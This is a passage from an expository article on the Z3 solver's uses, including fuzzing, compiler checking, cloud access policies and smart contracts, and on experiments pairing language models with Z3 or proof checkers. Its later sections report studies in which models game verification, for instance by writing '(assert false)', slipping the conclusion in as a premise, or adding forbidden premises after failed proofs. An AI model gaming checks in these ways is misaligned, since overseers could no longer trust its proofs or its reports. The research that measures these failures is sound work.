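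The solution gives the new input "godd", and reversing the other tests gives "bood", "gaod" and "goo!". Repeating the process on the new inputs eventually covers all 16 paths, including the one for "bad!".

Pex, another Microsoft tool, applies the method to tests for .NET programs. The programmer leaves the test's inputs unspecified, and Pex looks for values that take the program down different paths. If the test asserts that abs(x) ≥ 0, Pex treats a failure of the assertion as another path to reach. In code where integer overflow wraps around, x = −2147483648 makes the assertion fail.

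SAGE works on compiled programs, mainly the parts of Windows and Office that read files. It treats each byte of the file as a variable. In *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar give figures for one run of an Office program on a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions, and SAGE sent Z3 25,958 formulas. Z3 found 2,980 satisfiable, each of which gave a new test file, and 22,978 unsatisfiable. Solving the formulas took 16 minutes, while following the program and building them took 46 minutes.

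"Unsat" means that no input can pass the earlier tests in the same way and then take the other branch. SAGE drops the formula and loses nothing, provided the formula describes the program correctly. SAGE also moves on when Z3 runs out of time, but it may then miss a bug. Time-outs are a minor problem in practice because most formulas are easy. In about 90% of some 304,000 runs, Z3 averaged 0.1 seconds or less per formula. SAGE can also miss bugs because it deliberately limits how often it reverses the same test.

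SAGE runs the real program on every new file and watches for memory errors, so its crash reports don't rely on Z3 or the encoding being correct. If the encoding is wrong, the program takes a different path from the one SAGE predicted, which usually just wastes a test. Bounimova and colleagues tracked the instructions that SAGE did not handle properly. More than 90% of the most serious cases were bit-shift instructions, so the team added support for them.

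Microsoft ran SAGE for more than 500 machine-years between 2007 and 2013. During the development of Windows 7, SAGE found about a third of all the bugs Microsoft discovered by file fuzzing. Teams usually ran SAGE last, so the other methods had already missed these bugs. The share is therefore better evidence than a simple count, although it covers only file fuzzing. Bounimova and colleagues could not publish the number of crashes, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per bug.

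The *SAGE* article also describes a bug in the Windows code for animated cursors that Microsoft fixed with an emergency patch in April 2007. Extensive random testing had missed it. Starting from a valid cursor file, and with no information about the file format, SAGE produced a file that triggered the bug after 7,706 tests. This took 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core.

### Checking what a compiler changes

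A compiler rewrites programs to make them faster, and a faulty rewrite can break correct code. Alive2 checks individual rewrites in LLVM, a compiler system for languages such as C, C++, Rust and Swift. It compares each function before and after an optimization and reports an error if the optimized function can do something the original could not.

Alive2 checks for refinement, which means that every behaviour of the new version of the code is one that the old version allowed. The two versions do not have to be equivalent because, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change the meaning of code in ways that the language allows. Suppose a compiler replaces the test abs(x) ≥ 0 with "true". If negation wraps around, this is wrong for x = −2147483648. But the C standard leaves the result of that negation undefined, so the compiler may choose any behaviour for it, and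 the replacement is correct.

Alive2 found an error in an optimization that changed how four 8-bit numbers were added, from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + c) + (b + d). In both versions, the additions were marked as never overflowing. If a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the running total in the original goes from 100 to 0, then 100, then 0. In the optimized version, a + c is 200, which exceeds the maximum of 127, so the result is undefined instead of 0. The developers fixed the error by removing the no-overflow marking.

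Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran *Alive2* on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's tests. It reported 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail under this kind of checking. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and the two groups had fixed 28 of them by publication. The team also found six soundness bugs in Z3.

On complete programs, Alive2 reached a verdict far less often. The team compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and gave Z3 one minute and one gigabyte of memory per query. Optimizations changed about 24,400 functions, counting a function again each time it changed. The totals for all five programs were:

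| Result | Pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| Optimization proved correct | 5,364 |
| Optimization wrong | 84 |
| Out of time | 5,472 |
| Out of memory | 462 |
| Code uses a feature that Alive2 does not support | 12,840 |

Alive2 proved about 22% of the changes correct. Raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Most of the rest involved unsupported features, such as pointers to functions, so better encodings would help more than a faster solver.

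Alive2 treats a time-out as no verdict and does not report an error. A "sat" result does not always lead to a bug report either. If a function contains a call that Alive2 does not support, the encoding allows the call to do almost anything. A counterexample that depends on such a call may not be real, so Alive2 reports the unsupported feature instead of a bug.

"Unsat" is also a limited result here, because Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so the proof covers only runs that stay within that number. To see how much the tool misses, Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 bugs that other people had reported, and it found 29. Of the seven it missed, five involved an assumption that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, one needed a loop to run about 65,000 times, and one involved an infinite loop. This test gives a better idea of Alive2's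 reliability than a count of the bugs it has found, and few builders of such tools publish a test like it.

An Alive2 proof relies on the correctness of Z3, Alive2's 23,000 lines of code, the part of LLVM that reads programs, and Alive2's definition of each instruction. The instructions were hard to define because LLVM's manual was ambiguous. One instruction, which chooses between two values, had at least five possible meanings when an input was undefined, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which optimizations were wrong. The project led to eight corrections to the manual.

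Other compiler developers have since copied the approach. PyPy's *Finding JIT Optimizer Bugs using SMT Solvers and Fuzzing* (2022) describes how a developer of PyPy, a fast version of Python, used Z3 to find errors in its optimizations of integer arithmetic. He got the idea partly from Alive2, after a student had found a program that PyPy compiled incorrectly.

### Comparing cloud access policies

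AWS customers write policies that state who may use their data. A policy allows a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. Rules can interact in ways that are easy to misread. Consider this policy:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

A customer might want to know whether every request that the policy allows comes from network A, organization 1 or organization 2. Zelkova, a tool that AWS built, compares the customer's policy with a reference policy that allows requests from those three sources and no others. It translates both policies into formulas and searches for a request that the customer's policy allows and the reference policy does not. No such request exists in this example, because a request from outside network A and both organizations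 can match an "allow" rule only if it comes from network B, and the last rule then denies it. The result is "unsat", which means that the customer's policy is no more permissive than the reference.

Most customers do not write reference policies. Another AWS service, IAM Access Analyzer, uses Zelkova to produce a short list of who has access, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended. For the policy above, the list would contain network A, organization 2, and organization 1 on network B. The entry for organization 2 is slightly too broad because the policy denies its requests from network B. AWS accepts this imprecision to keep the list short and free of exceptions.

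By 2022, AWS was sending SMT solvers a billion queries a day for such checks. Z3 did not answer all of them. Zelkova runs several solvers at once, including two based on Z3, along with cvc5 and its predecessor CVC4, and uses the first answer. This makes it faster, but a wrong answer from any one solver can decide the result. AWS had planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5. In tests, cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The developers fixed the cause of certain time-outs, but cvc5 was still too slow on some queries, so AWS kept both.

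One service that uses Zelkova blocks public access to stored files. If the solvers return no result within 30 seconds, the service treats the policy as making the files public and blocks access. This protects the data, but customers can lose access without changing anything if a new solver version is slower on their policy. To reduce this risk, the service avoids the solvers where it can. *Block Public Access* (2020) describes a method that first removes the parts of a policy that concern only trusted users. In most cases, a simple inspection of the remaining text is then enough.

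The result also depends on what "public" means. One of Zelkova's criteria is whether a policy allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). Policies just above and just below this threshold get different results, though they may be equally risky. Solvers can apply the threshold consistently, but AWS has to choose it. Customers also have to trust that Zelkova's formulas match the decisions of the engine that handles their requests.

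### Smart contracts and 256-bit arithmetic

Smart contracts often control money, and their code is hard to change once it is on a blockchain. Their arithmetic usually wraps around at 2²⁵⁶. Suppose a contract checks that the sender's balance is at least n · v, then sends an amount v to each of n people. With unbounded integers, this check would guarantee that the balance covers every payment, but with 256-bit numbers, n = 2 and v = 2²⁵⁵ give a product of 0. A sender with an empty balance then passes the check, and each recipient gets 2²⁵⁵ units.

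The correct encoding depends on the language version. In Solidity, the main language for such contracts, multiplication silently wrapped around before version 0.8 when the result was too large. Since version 0.8, it cancels the transaction by default. A verifier that applied the new rule to an old contract would miss the error.

Bjørner and Nachmanson name Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts, among the users of Z3's arithmetic. Prices, interest and exchange rates all involve multiplying or dividing one variable by another, so verifiers for smart contracts often send Z3 formulas that contain these operations. Multiplication is the difficult part whether a verifier encodes the numbers as bit-vectors or as bounded integers.

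If Z3 returns "unsat", no transaction covered by the formula can violate the rule being checked. This result applies to the real contract only if the tool correctly describes how the blockchain executes code and what other contracts may do when the contract calls them. For example, if the tool assumes that a called contract never calls back, the proof does not cover an attack that calls back before the first call has finished. If Z3 returns "unknown", the rule remains unproved. The auditor can simplify the rule, split it into cases or limit the size of the numbers, but a proof for small numbers would not cover v = 2²⁵⁵.

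## Experiments on checking the reasoning of language models

Zelkova translates every access policy by the same fixed rules, so its developers can test the translation once and rely on it for every customer. English has no such rules, so someone has to decide what each sentence of an English argument means before Z3 can check it. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for this step. In their experiments, Z3 rarely fails on the resulting formulas, but the translations are often wrong.

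### Translate, solve, repair

Most systems follow the same procedure:

1. A language model reads the text, declares the people, things and properties in it, and writes a formula for each premise and for the claim.
2. Z3 tests the claim and its negation against the premises.
3. If the code contains an error, the language model receives the error message and tries again.
4. If Z3 finds a contradiction or a counterexample, the system may send that back too, so that the language model can correct the translation or its answer.

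SatLM and Logic-LM, both from 2023, set the pattern of having a language model state a problem's constraints and a solver find the solution. Logic-LM also returns error messages to the language model so that it can fix its program. If no version runs, the language model answers the question directly.

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) lists Logic-LM's results with GPT-4. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Logic-LM answered 43.0% correctly. GPT-4 answered 35.1% correctly when it reasoned step by step without a solver. Logic-LM also did better on three of the four other test sets. On the fourth, PrOntoQA, whose questions need five simple deductions in a row, Logic-LM scored 83.2% and GPT-4 without a solver scored 98.8%.

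Later systems check more than syntax. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a second round of repair, which tests whether the translated premises are consistent. If they contradict each other, the language model gets an explanation of the conflict and revises its translation.

Other systems check the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into SMT-LIB and uses Z3-style solver feedback to correct it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which checks the logic with Z3 and the facts with a web search. For example, Z3 can confirm that if the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992, 33 years had passed by 2025, but only the search can show that it was launched in 1990.

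Language models can also call Z3 as a tool. In *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol*, Szeider (2025) built a server that gives them access to Z3 and several other solvers. The language model writes its formula piece by piece, and the server checks each piece before accepting it. A separate language-model reviewer then compares the result with the original problem. In 100 runs on 20 problems, five of them for Z3, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right result every time. Szeider did not test Claude without a solver, so the experiment does not show how many of the problems Claude could have solved alone.

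A programmer's blog post, *The Model Proposes, the Engines Dispose* (2026), describes a stricter server that withholds an answer until Z3 or another program has confirmed every claim in it. The server also checks that the confirmed statement matches the one in the answer, since a language model could prove a different statement from the one it gives the user.

### A rule translated backwards

Suppose a company has the rule "Staff may work remotely only if they finished training". Dana finished training, and a chatbot tells her that she may work remotely. This does not follow from the rule, which makes training necessary but not sufficient. Dana's job may still require her to be in the office. A language model that translates "only if" as "if" reverses the rule.

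```
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-fun MayWorkRemotely (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun FinishedTraining (Person) Bool)
(declare-const dana Person)

(assert (FinishedTraining dana))
(assert (not (MayWorkRemotely dana)))      ; the claim, negated

(push 1)                                   ; backwards
(assert (forall ((p Person))
          (=> (FinishedTraining p) (MayWorkRemotely p))))
(check-sat)                                ; unsat
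(pop 1)

(push 1)                                   ; correct
(assert (forall ((p Person))
          (=> (MayWorkRemotely p) (FinishedTraining p))))
(check-sat)                                ; sat
(pop 1)
```

Under the backwards rule, everyone who finished training may work remotely, so Z3 returns "unsat", which appears to prove the chatbot's claim. Under the correct rule, Z3 returns "sat" with a counterexample in which Dana finished training but may not work remotely. Z3 also returns "sat" when the claim itself is asserted, so the premises neither prove nor disprove it.

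The usual repairs would not catch this mistake, because the backwards code parses, its premises are consistent, and Z3 decides the formula correctly. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) calls such results "verified hallucinations".

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) distinguishes eight kinds of mistranslation, including reversing an implication, writing "some" for "all", and swapping the two sides of a relation, so that "Ann manages Bob" becomes "Bob manages Ann". A language model can also leave out a premise or invent one.

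### Testing a translation on concrete cases

Raza and Milic-Frayling developed a method called Semantic Self-Verification, which tests each translated rule on examples. The language model uses the English sentence to describe one situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids. Z3 then checks whether the translated formula allows the first and forbids the second.

The remote-work rule forbids, for example, a situation in which Lee may work remotely without having finished training. The backwards formula restricts only people who finished training, so it allows this situation and fails the check. The language model then receives the failing example and looks for the error, which may be in the formula, the definitions or the example itself.

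If all the examples pass, along with some checks on the form of the program, the system marks its answer as verified. Otherwise it tries other translations, and if none passes, it returns its best answer without the mark. These are the results with GPT-4, in percent:

| Test set | Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Logic-LM | Semantic Self-Verification | Share of answers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
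| AR-LSAT | 230 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 71.3 | 21.7 |
| FOLIO | 204 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 25.0 |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 43.7 |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 98.0 | 75.2 |

All of the roughly 1,000 verified answers were right once the researchers had corrected errors in the test sets. On AR-LSAT, only 94.0% of the verified answers matched the test set before the corrections, but the original exam key supported the corrections. AR-LSAT had only about 50 verified answers, so the true error rate for puzzles of this difficulty could still be as high as 6%.

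The examples produced only part of the improvement over Logic-LM. Without repairs and retries, the system scored 55.7% on AR-LSAT, so a better way of writing the code accounts for 12.7 of the 28.3 points gained, and repairs and retries for the other 15.6.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system verified no answers on AR-LSAT and only 16.2% on ProofWriter. Across all the test sets, five wrong answers passed the check. In one case, the translation had merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single property, and no example separated the two. In another, the formula and the example both turned "Fiona is quiet" into its opposite, and the check cannot detect an error that the language model makes in both.

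### Sending only some claims to Z3

Many sentences have no obvious translation into a formula. VERGE, which Singh and colleagues developed at Amazon Web Services, therefore splits an answer into claims and sorts them by type. Z3 checks logical, mathematical and temporal claims. A group of language models evaluates claims that are vague, probabilistic or a matter of common sense, as well as any claim whose formula fails to run.

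If a claim contradicts the premises, VERGE looks for a small set of statements whose removal would resolve the conflict, and the language model revises them. This specific feedback improved results on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles with many interlocking clues. VERGE scored 91.0% with GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, but only 72.5% when VERGE reported only that the answer was inconsistent.

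VERGE accepts an answer if its claims are consistent with each other and its score is at least 0.75. A proved claim counts as 1.0, a claim that the judges support as 0.9, and a claim that the premises leave open as 0.7, and VERGE deducts from the total if these scores are uneven. An answer with three proved claims and one open claim would score about 0.80 and pass. An answer that Z3 never checked also passes if the judges support every claim.

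Policies and laws often combine vague terms with strict logic in the same sentence. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) introduces Logitext, a language for such documents. Logitext keeps vague clauses in English and gives each one a true/false variable. For example, a rule may require a moderator to remove a post if it is both hateful and an immediate threat. A language model judges each condition, and Z3 combines the two judgements.

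Logitext can also create test posts for a policy. Z3 chooses a combination of clauses that the policy covers, and the language model writes a post to match. On policies with 6 to 21 clauses, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that Z3 listed. The length of the list is part of the reason, because 21 clauses have about two million combinations of truth values, and a language model has to write out each valid one.

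Oh and colleagues tested Logitext on ten classification tasks, with 50 or 100 examples each, and it did better than ordinary prompting on seven of them. But its losses were larger than its gains, so it averaged 61.7%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary prompting. On one task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, accuracy fell from 72% to 33%. The ten tasks did not include the content-moderation policies, on which Logitext had done well in a smaller test.

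Oh and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to wrong judgements about single clauses. Z3 cannot correct a clause's truth value if it is wrong, whereas a language model that reads the whole document can misjudge a clause and still reach the right answer.

### Z3 as a tie-breaker

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system that uses Z3 even more sparingly. The system, FregeLogic, decides whether syllogisms are valid. Language models make mistakes on this task because they tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject arguments with absurd ones. Five classifiers, built from three language models with different prompts, vote on each syllogism, and Z3 decides only when the vote is 3 to 2.

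On 960 syllogisms, the vote alone was right 93.4% of the time, and adding Z3 raised this to 94.3%. Z3 changed the majority's answer 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if each decision were a coin toss, so the gain may be luck.

When Z3 decided every syllogism, accuracy was only 74.7%. Z3 correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones, because the language model often mistranslated the premises. One syllogism began, "There are no humans that are not made of glass." This means that all humans are made of glass, but the model translated it as "no humans are made of glass", so the conclusion no longer followed.

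A mistranslation usually breaks a proof and seldom creates one. From these figures, a "valid" verdict from Z3 alone was right about 96% of the time, but an "invalid" verdict only about 67%. The backwards rule about Dana is an example of the rarer and more dangerous mistake that creates a proof.

### How often each step fails

The procedure can fail in four ways. The language model's output may not parse, the translation may be wrong, a premise that people take for granted may be missing, or Z3 may return "unknown". Some of the figures below come from *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project that trained language models to reason with Z3.

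| Failure | Measured by | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Output does not parse or run | Singh and colleagues | About 70% of formulas from GPT-OSS-20B, under 10% from larger language models |
| | Akinfaderin and Diallo | About 22% with free-form output, almost none with an enforced format |
| | Ganguly and colleagues | 41.3% of a small language model's calls to Z3 before training, 19.0% after |
| Wrong translation | Raza and Milic-Frayling | 77% of a sample of answers that failed verification |
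| | Akinfaderin and Diallo | About 25% of syllogisms when Z3 decided alone |
| No verdict from Z3 | Raza and Milic-Frayling | None observed |
| | Akinfaderin and Diallo | None in 76 split votes |
| | Ganguly and colleagues | 10.3% of a small language model's calls before training, 0.4% after |

Output that does not parse is the easiest failure to fix, because the system detects it immediately. FregeLogic almost eliminated it by making the language model fill in a form with the terms and type of each premise. This works for syllogisms because they all have the same structure.

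Z3 rarely returns "unknown" in these experiments, partly because of the problems chosen. VERGE limits its formulas to equality and linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers, which Z3 can decide, and most logic puzzles involve only a few people or objects. In the Sequent-Prover project, training removed most of the calls that ended without a verdict even though the problems stayed the same, so the way the language model wrote its formulas had probably caused them.

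Wrong translations are hard to count because someone has to judge what the text means. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate logic problems and prove the answers in the proof checker Lean. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine 124 cases in which a proof had led to a wrong answer, and it classified the translation as faithful in 95.

If a translation is faithful and the proof is correct, the answer has to be right. So in those 95 cases, either the test set's answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or Claude missed an error in the translation. Kim and colleagues found examples of both bad test questions and missed errors. Seven problems, for example, had contradictory premises. In another, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and Claude did not notice. Counts that rely on a language model as judge can therefore miss many translation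 errors.

None of these studies directly measures how often background premises are missing. Suppose a contract requires a company to return all materials on request. Most people would conclude that the company must return a confidential report, but Z3 cannot prove this without the premise that the report counts as material. *Know Your Limits* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, found many cases in which language models accepted a conclusion that the solver could neither prove nor refute because such a premise was missing.

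The problem is probably worse when a question depends on general knowledge. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, tested five language models and found that translation into SMT formulas raised accuracy by up to 34.8% on logical tasks and lowered it by up to 44.5% on factual ones.

Even a syllogism can depend on an unstated premise. For example, "All humans are made of glass, and everything made of glass is indestructible, so some indestructible things are humans" is valid only if humans exist. Akinfaderin and Diallo added such existence premises to their formulas because the test set's answers depend on them.

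A language model can supply missing premises itself, as VERUS-LM instructs it to do, but it may then add something that the text does not support. *Know Your Limits* also reports this error. The system in *VeriFin* (2026), which checks financial claims against company filings, is more cautious. It declines to give a verdict if it cannot find the necessary facts and a documented way to calculate the figure.

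### Agreement among several translations

One way to look for wrong translations is to compare several translations of the same claim. VERGE generates three formulas for each claim and uses Z3 to check whether they are equivalent. Z3 compares two formulas by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. The correct and backwards versions of the remote-work rule are not equivalent, because they give different results for a person who finished training but may not work remotely. VERGE accepts a translation if at least two of the three formulas are equivalent.

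This would be a strong check if the errors were independent. If each of the three translations had a 10% chance of containing the same error, the chance that at least two were wrong would be only 2.8%. But if the language model mistranslates a phrase such as "only if" the same way every time, all three translations will agree on the wrong rule.

An experiment with Logitext suggests that language models often repeat their errors. Oh and colleagues had a small language model judge each message 100 times against the clauses of a moderation policy. For a given message and clause, the model was usually either right every time or wrong every time. It was judging meaning rather than translating text into formulas, but the results show that a second attempt by the same model may add little.

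In the 2025 study of five language models, Ganguly and colleagues compared the structure of different formulas for the same problem. On logical tasks, greater variation between the formulas was a good sign of an error. In over 93% of random pairs of one wrong and one correct result, the wrong one showed more variation. The language models' confidence in individual words did not reveal the errors.

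Examples like those in Semantic Self-Verification are a better test than repeated translation. Deciding whether Lee's case breaks the rule is a different task from writing the rule as a formula, so a language model is less likely to make the same mistake in both, though the error about Fiona shows that it still can.

### How much Z3 adds to a language model

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they also ran VERGE without Z3 and left all the checking to language models. The table shows the results with GPT-OSS-120B, in percent. "Best prompting" is the highest score among three methods that use no solver: reasoning step by step, voting over several attempts, and asking the model to revise its own answer.

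| Test set | Best prompting | VERGE without Z3 | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 42.9 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter | 67.2 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0 | 70.2 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 88.7 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 41.8 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

Removing Z3 from VERGE lowered its score by an average of 13.4 percentage points. That drop overstates Z3's value on ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT, where VERGE without Z3 did worse than ordinary prompting. With Z3, VERGE scored 7.0 points higher than the best prompting method on ZebraLogic and 3.0 points higher on AR-LSAT.

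The prompting scores on FOLIO are also questionable. GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.0% when it reasoned step by step, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers, while the much older GPT-4 scored 70.6%. Something in the set-up, such as the method of extracting answers, may have lowered the scores.

With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, about 70% of the formulas did not parse, so the language-model judges did much of the checking. VERGE still scored 89.2% on FOLIO with this model, more than with the larger one. Much of its gain there must therefore come from repeated revision and the judges.

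Singh and colleagues also reran Logic-LM with newer language models. On AR-LSAT, Logic-LM scored 19.9% with GPT-OSS-120B, while the same model scored 87.8% by reasoning step by step. With GPT-4, the solver had helped. Direct reasoning has improved greatly since then, but Logic-LM still depends on translating the whole problem, and Singh and colleagues report that many of these translations are invalid.

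Translating the whole problem can still work well when the text is already close to formal logic. An earlier system called Proof of Thought scored 98.4% on ProofWriter, whose simple sentences come from a computer program. That was well above VERGE's score, but Proof of Thought scored only 54.2% on FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English.

Z3 therefore seems most useful for problems with many interlocking constraints and for listing every valid combination. It is unclear how much Z3 would add to the best language models of late 2026, because the VERGE experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models overtook long ago.

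### Training on Z3's verdicts

Most of these systems use existing language models, but Ganguly and colleagues trained models to work with Z3. Their agents, called Sequent-Prover, write a formula and read Z3's output. They can then revise the formula or try another query before answering.

To create training examples, the researchers had a teacher language model attempt each problem several times. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer with a formula that ran, used the content of the problem and was not trivial. The agents first learned to imitate these attempts, then trained on pairs of good and bad attempts to learn to favour the good ones.

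Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on 37 test sets from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. On 180 problems held out from training, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 65.7% to 86.9%.

A larger agent, with 27 billion parameters, had less room to improve, scoring 99.1% before training and 99.5% after. In the main comparisons, the untrained language models also had access to Z3, so these gains show the value of learning to use Z3, not of Z3 itself.

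If training of this kind rewards a language model whenever Z3 returns "unsat", the language model can earn the reward without translating the problem. The command `(assert false)` produces "unsat" immediately. Checking that the premises are consistent would catch this trick, but it can miss a conclusion that the language model has added as a premise. If "Dana may work remotely" is among the premises, negating that claim produces a contradiction, so Z3 returns "unsat" whatever the company's rule is.

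A language model rewarded only for correct answers can guess the right answer and attach a meaningless formula to it. Ganguly and colleagues therefore also checked whether formulas were trivial and whether they used the content of the problem. When they retrained the small agent without these two checks, its accuracy on five difficult test sets fell only from 58.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy does not measure whether the formulas became less faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that no automatic check can guarantee that a formula preserves the meaning of a text.

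Kim and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in existing language models by testing them on 303 logic problems, with Lean instead of Z3. They sometimes told GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 which answer to prove, even if it was wrong. When the language models wrote the translation and the proof together, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

When the researchers instead fixed the translation before asking for a proof, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, although its instructions did not allow this. In more than half of these, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. It tended to add premises after an earlier proof attempt had failed. Such additions are easy to detect by comparing the premises before and after the attempt.

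DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the premises at this stage, but it made errors in the original translation that no comparison could reveal. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that an interpretation of a premise would make the theorem trivial, but used that interpretation anyway.

Another way to train a language model is to reward each step of its reasoning. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, Z3 checked every step, and the language model was rewarded in proportion to the valid steps. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, about the same as with a reward for the whole chain. The stepwise reward also made the language model's confidence a better guide to whether it was right. However, rewarding valid steps could encourage a language model to add true but useless steps, such as restating a premise.

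Rewarding partial success made a language model less reliable in an experiment by Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), described in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained the model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and it succeeded 50% of the time with either partial credit or all-or-nothing rewards. But when shown true theorems, it recognized 65% of them after training with all-or-nothing rewards and only 34% after training with partial credit.

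Their method also makes trivial formulas impossible. A separate Python program checks each counterexample, and the researchers did not change these programs once training began. The language model supplies only the counterexample, so it cannot change the conditions that the counterexample has to meet. One of the researchers examined 177 of the programs' decisions by hand and found that 173 were right, with no sign that the language model had learned to exploit the checks.

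## Experiments on checking programs written by language models

A computer program has to be right for every input, so testing it on examples cannot prove it correct. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write code together with the contracts, loop invariants and other hints that Dafny or Verus needs to prove it correct. Code has a precise meaning, so nobody has to translate it from English. But the contract still has to express what a person wanted, and a language model can get that wrong just as it can mistranslate a rule.

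### The repair loop

Most systems repeat these steps until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out:

1. The language model reads a contract, or writes one from an English description, and produces the code.
2. It adds invariants, assertions and lemmas.
3. The verifier has Z3 check the verification conditions.
4. If Z3 proves all of them, the verifier accepts the program. Otherwise it reports which lines failed, and the language model revises the hints or the code.

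ExVerus, a repair system for Verus, gives the language model counterexamples because an error message alone does not show the model what to change. For example, in the earlier loop that adds 3 to s on each pass, the counterexample with i = 2 and n = 1 points to the missing invariant i ≤ n.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that developers want to hand over this work because most programmers have never learned to write invariants, assertions and arguments that loops end.

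### Success rates

The benchmarks differ in how much they leave for the language model to do. DafnyBench (Loughridge et al., 2024) supplies finished Dafny programs with the hints removed, and the language model only has to put hints back. AutoVerus, also from 2024, does a similar job for Rust functions by drafting a proof, improving it with general advice and then repairing it using Verus's error messages.

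Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark (2025) supplies only the specification, so the language model must write the code as well. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three collections of such tasks for Lean. Two of them, Verina and AlgoVeri, consist mostly of textbook problems. The researchers built the third, Lean4Commit0, from 108 real software libraries. Each library is one task, with an average of about five functions to write and five theorems to prove.

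| Benchmark | Verifier | Language model writes | Tasks | Language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | Hints | 782 | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| AutoVerus | Verus | Hints | 150 | GPT-4o | Over 90% |
| Vericoding | Dafny | Code and hints | 3,029 | Several | 82% |
| Vericoding | Verus | Code and hints | 2,334 | Several | 44% |
| Vericoding | Lean | Code and proof | 7,141 | Several | 27% |
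| Verina | Lean | Code and proof | 189 | GPT-5.5 | 77.2% |
| AlgoVeri | Lean | Code and proof | 77 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | Lean | Code and proof | 108 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% |

In every row, people or earlier programs had already set the specification, so the rates do not show whether a language model can write a good one. The rates also go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues reported that the best result for adding hints in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

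The last three rows come from P³, an agent that plans the program and its proof together. Other systems usually write the program first, which can make the proof needlessly hard. Li and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list. One program compares the first number with the largest of the rest. Its proof can follow the same steps, because the claim about the whole list follows from the same claim about the rest. Another program goes through the list and keeps a running maximum. It is shorter, but its proof needs a more general statement that holds for any starting value and isn't in the specification. An agent that has already chosen this program has to find that statement or start again.

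With each of four language models and on all three benchmarks, P³ solved more tasks than both an agent without special instructions and an agent that wrote the program first. Its lead over the better of the two was between 4.6 and 11.2 percentage points. Some of these leads are small (4.6 points on Lean4Commit0 is five libraries), and Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the fact that P³ led in every combination is stronger evidence than any single difference.

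Even the best agent failed on more than three quarters of the libraries, with a limit of 30 dollars and three hours per task. One difficulty is that a library's functions must behave consistently with each other. In a library that stores settings, for example, looking up a setting must return the value the program stored last, unless another value has higher priority. Proving this requires reasoning about the storage and lookup functions together.

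### Accepted code that is wrong

A verifier proves only what the contract states. Suppose a language model has to write a sorting function and produces this Dafny program:

```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
{
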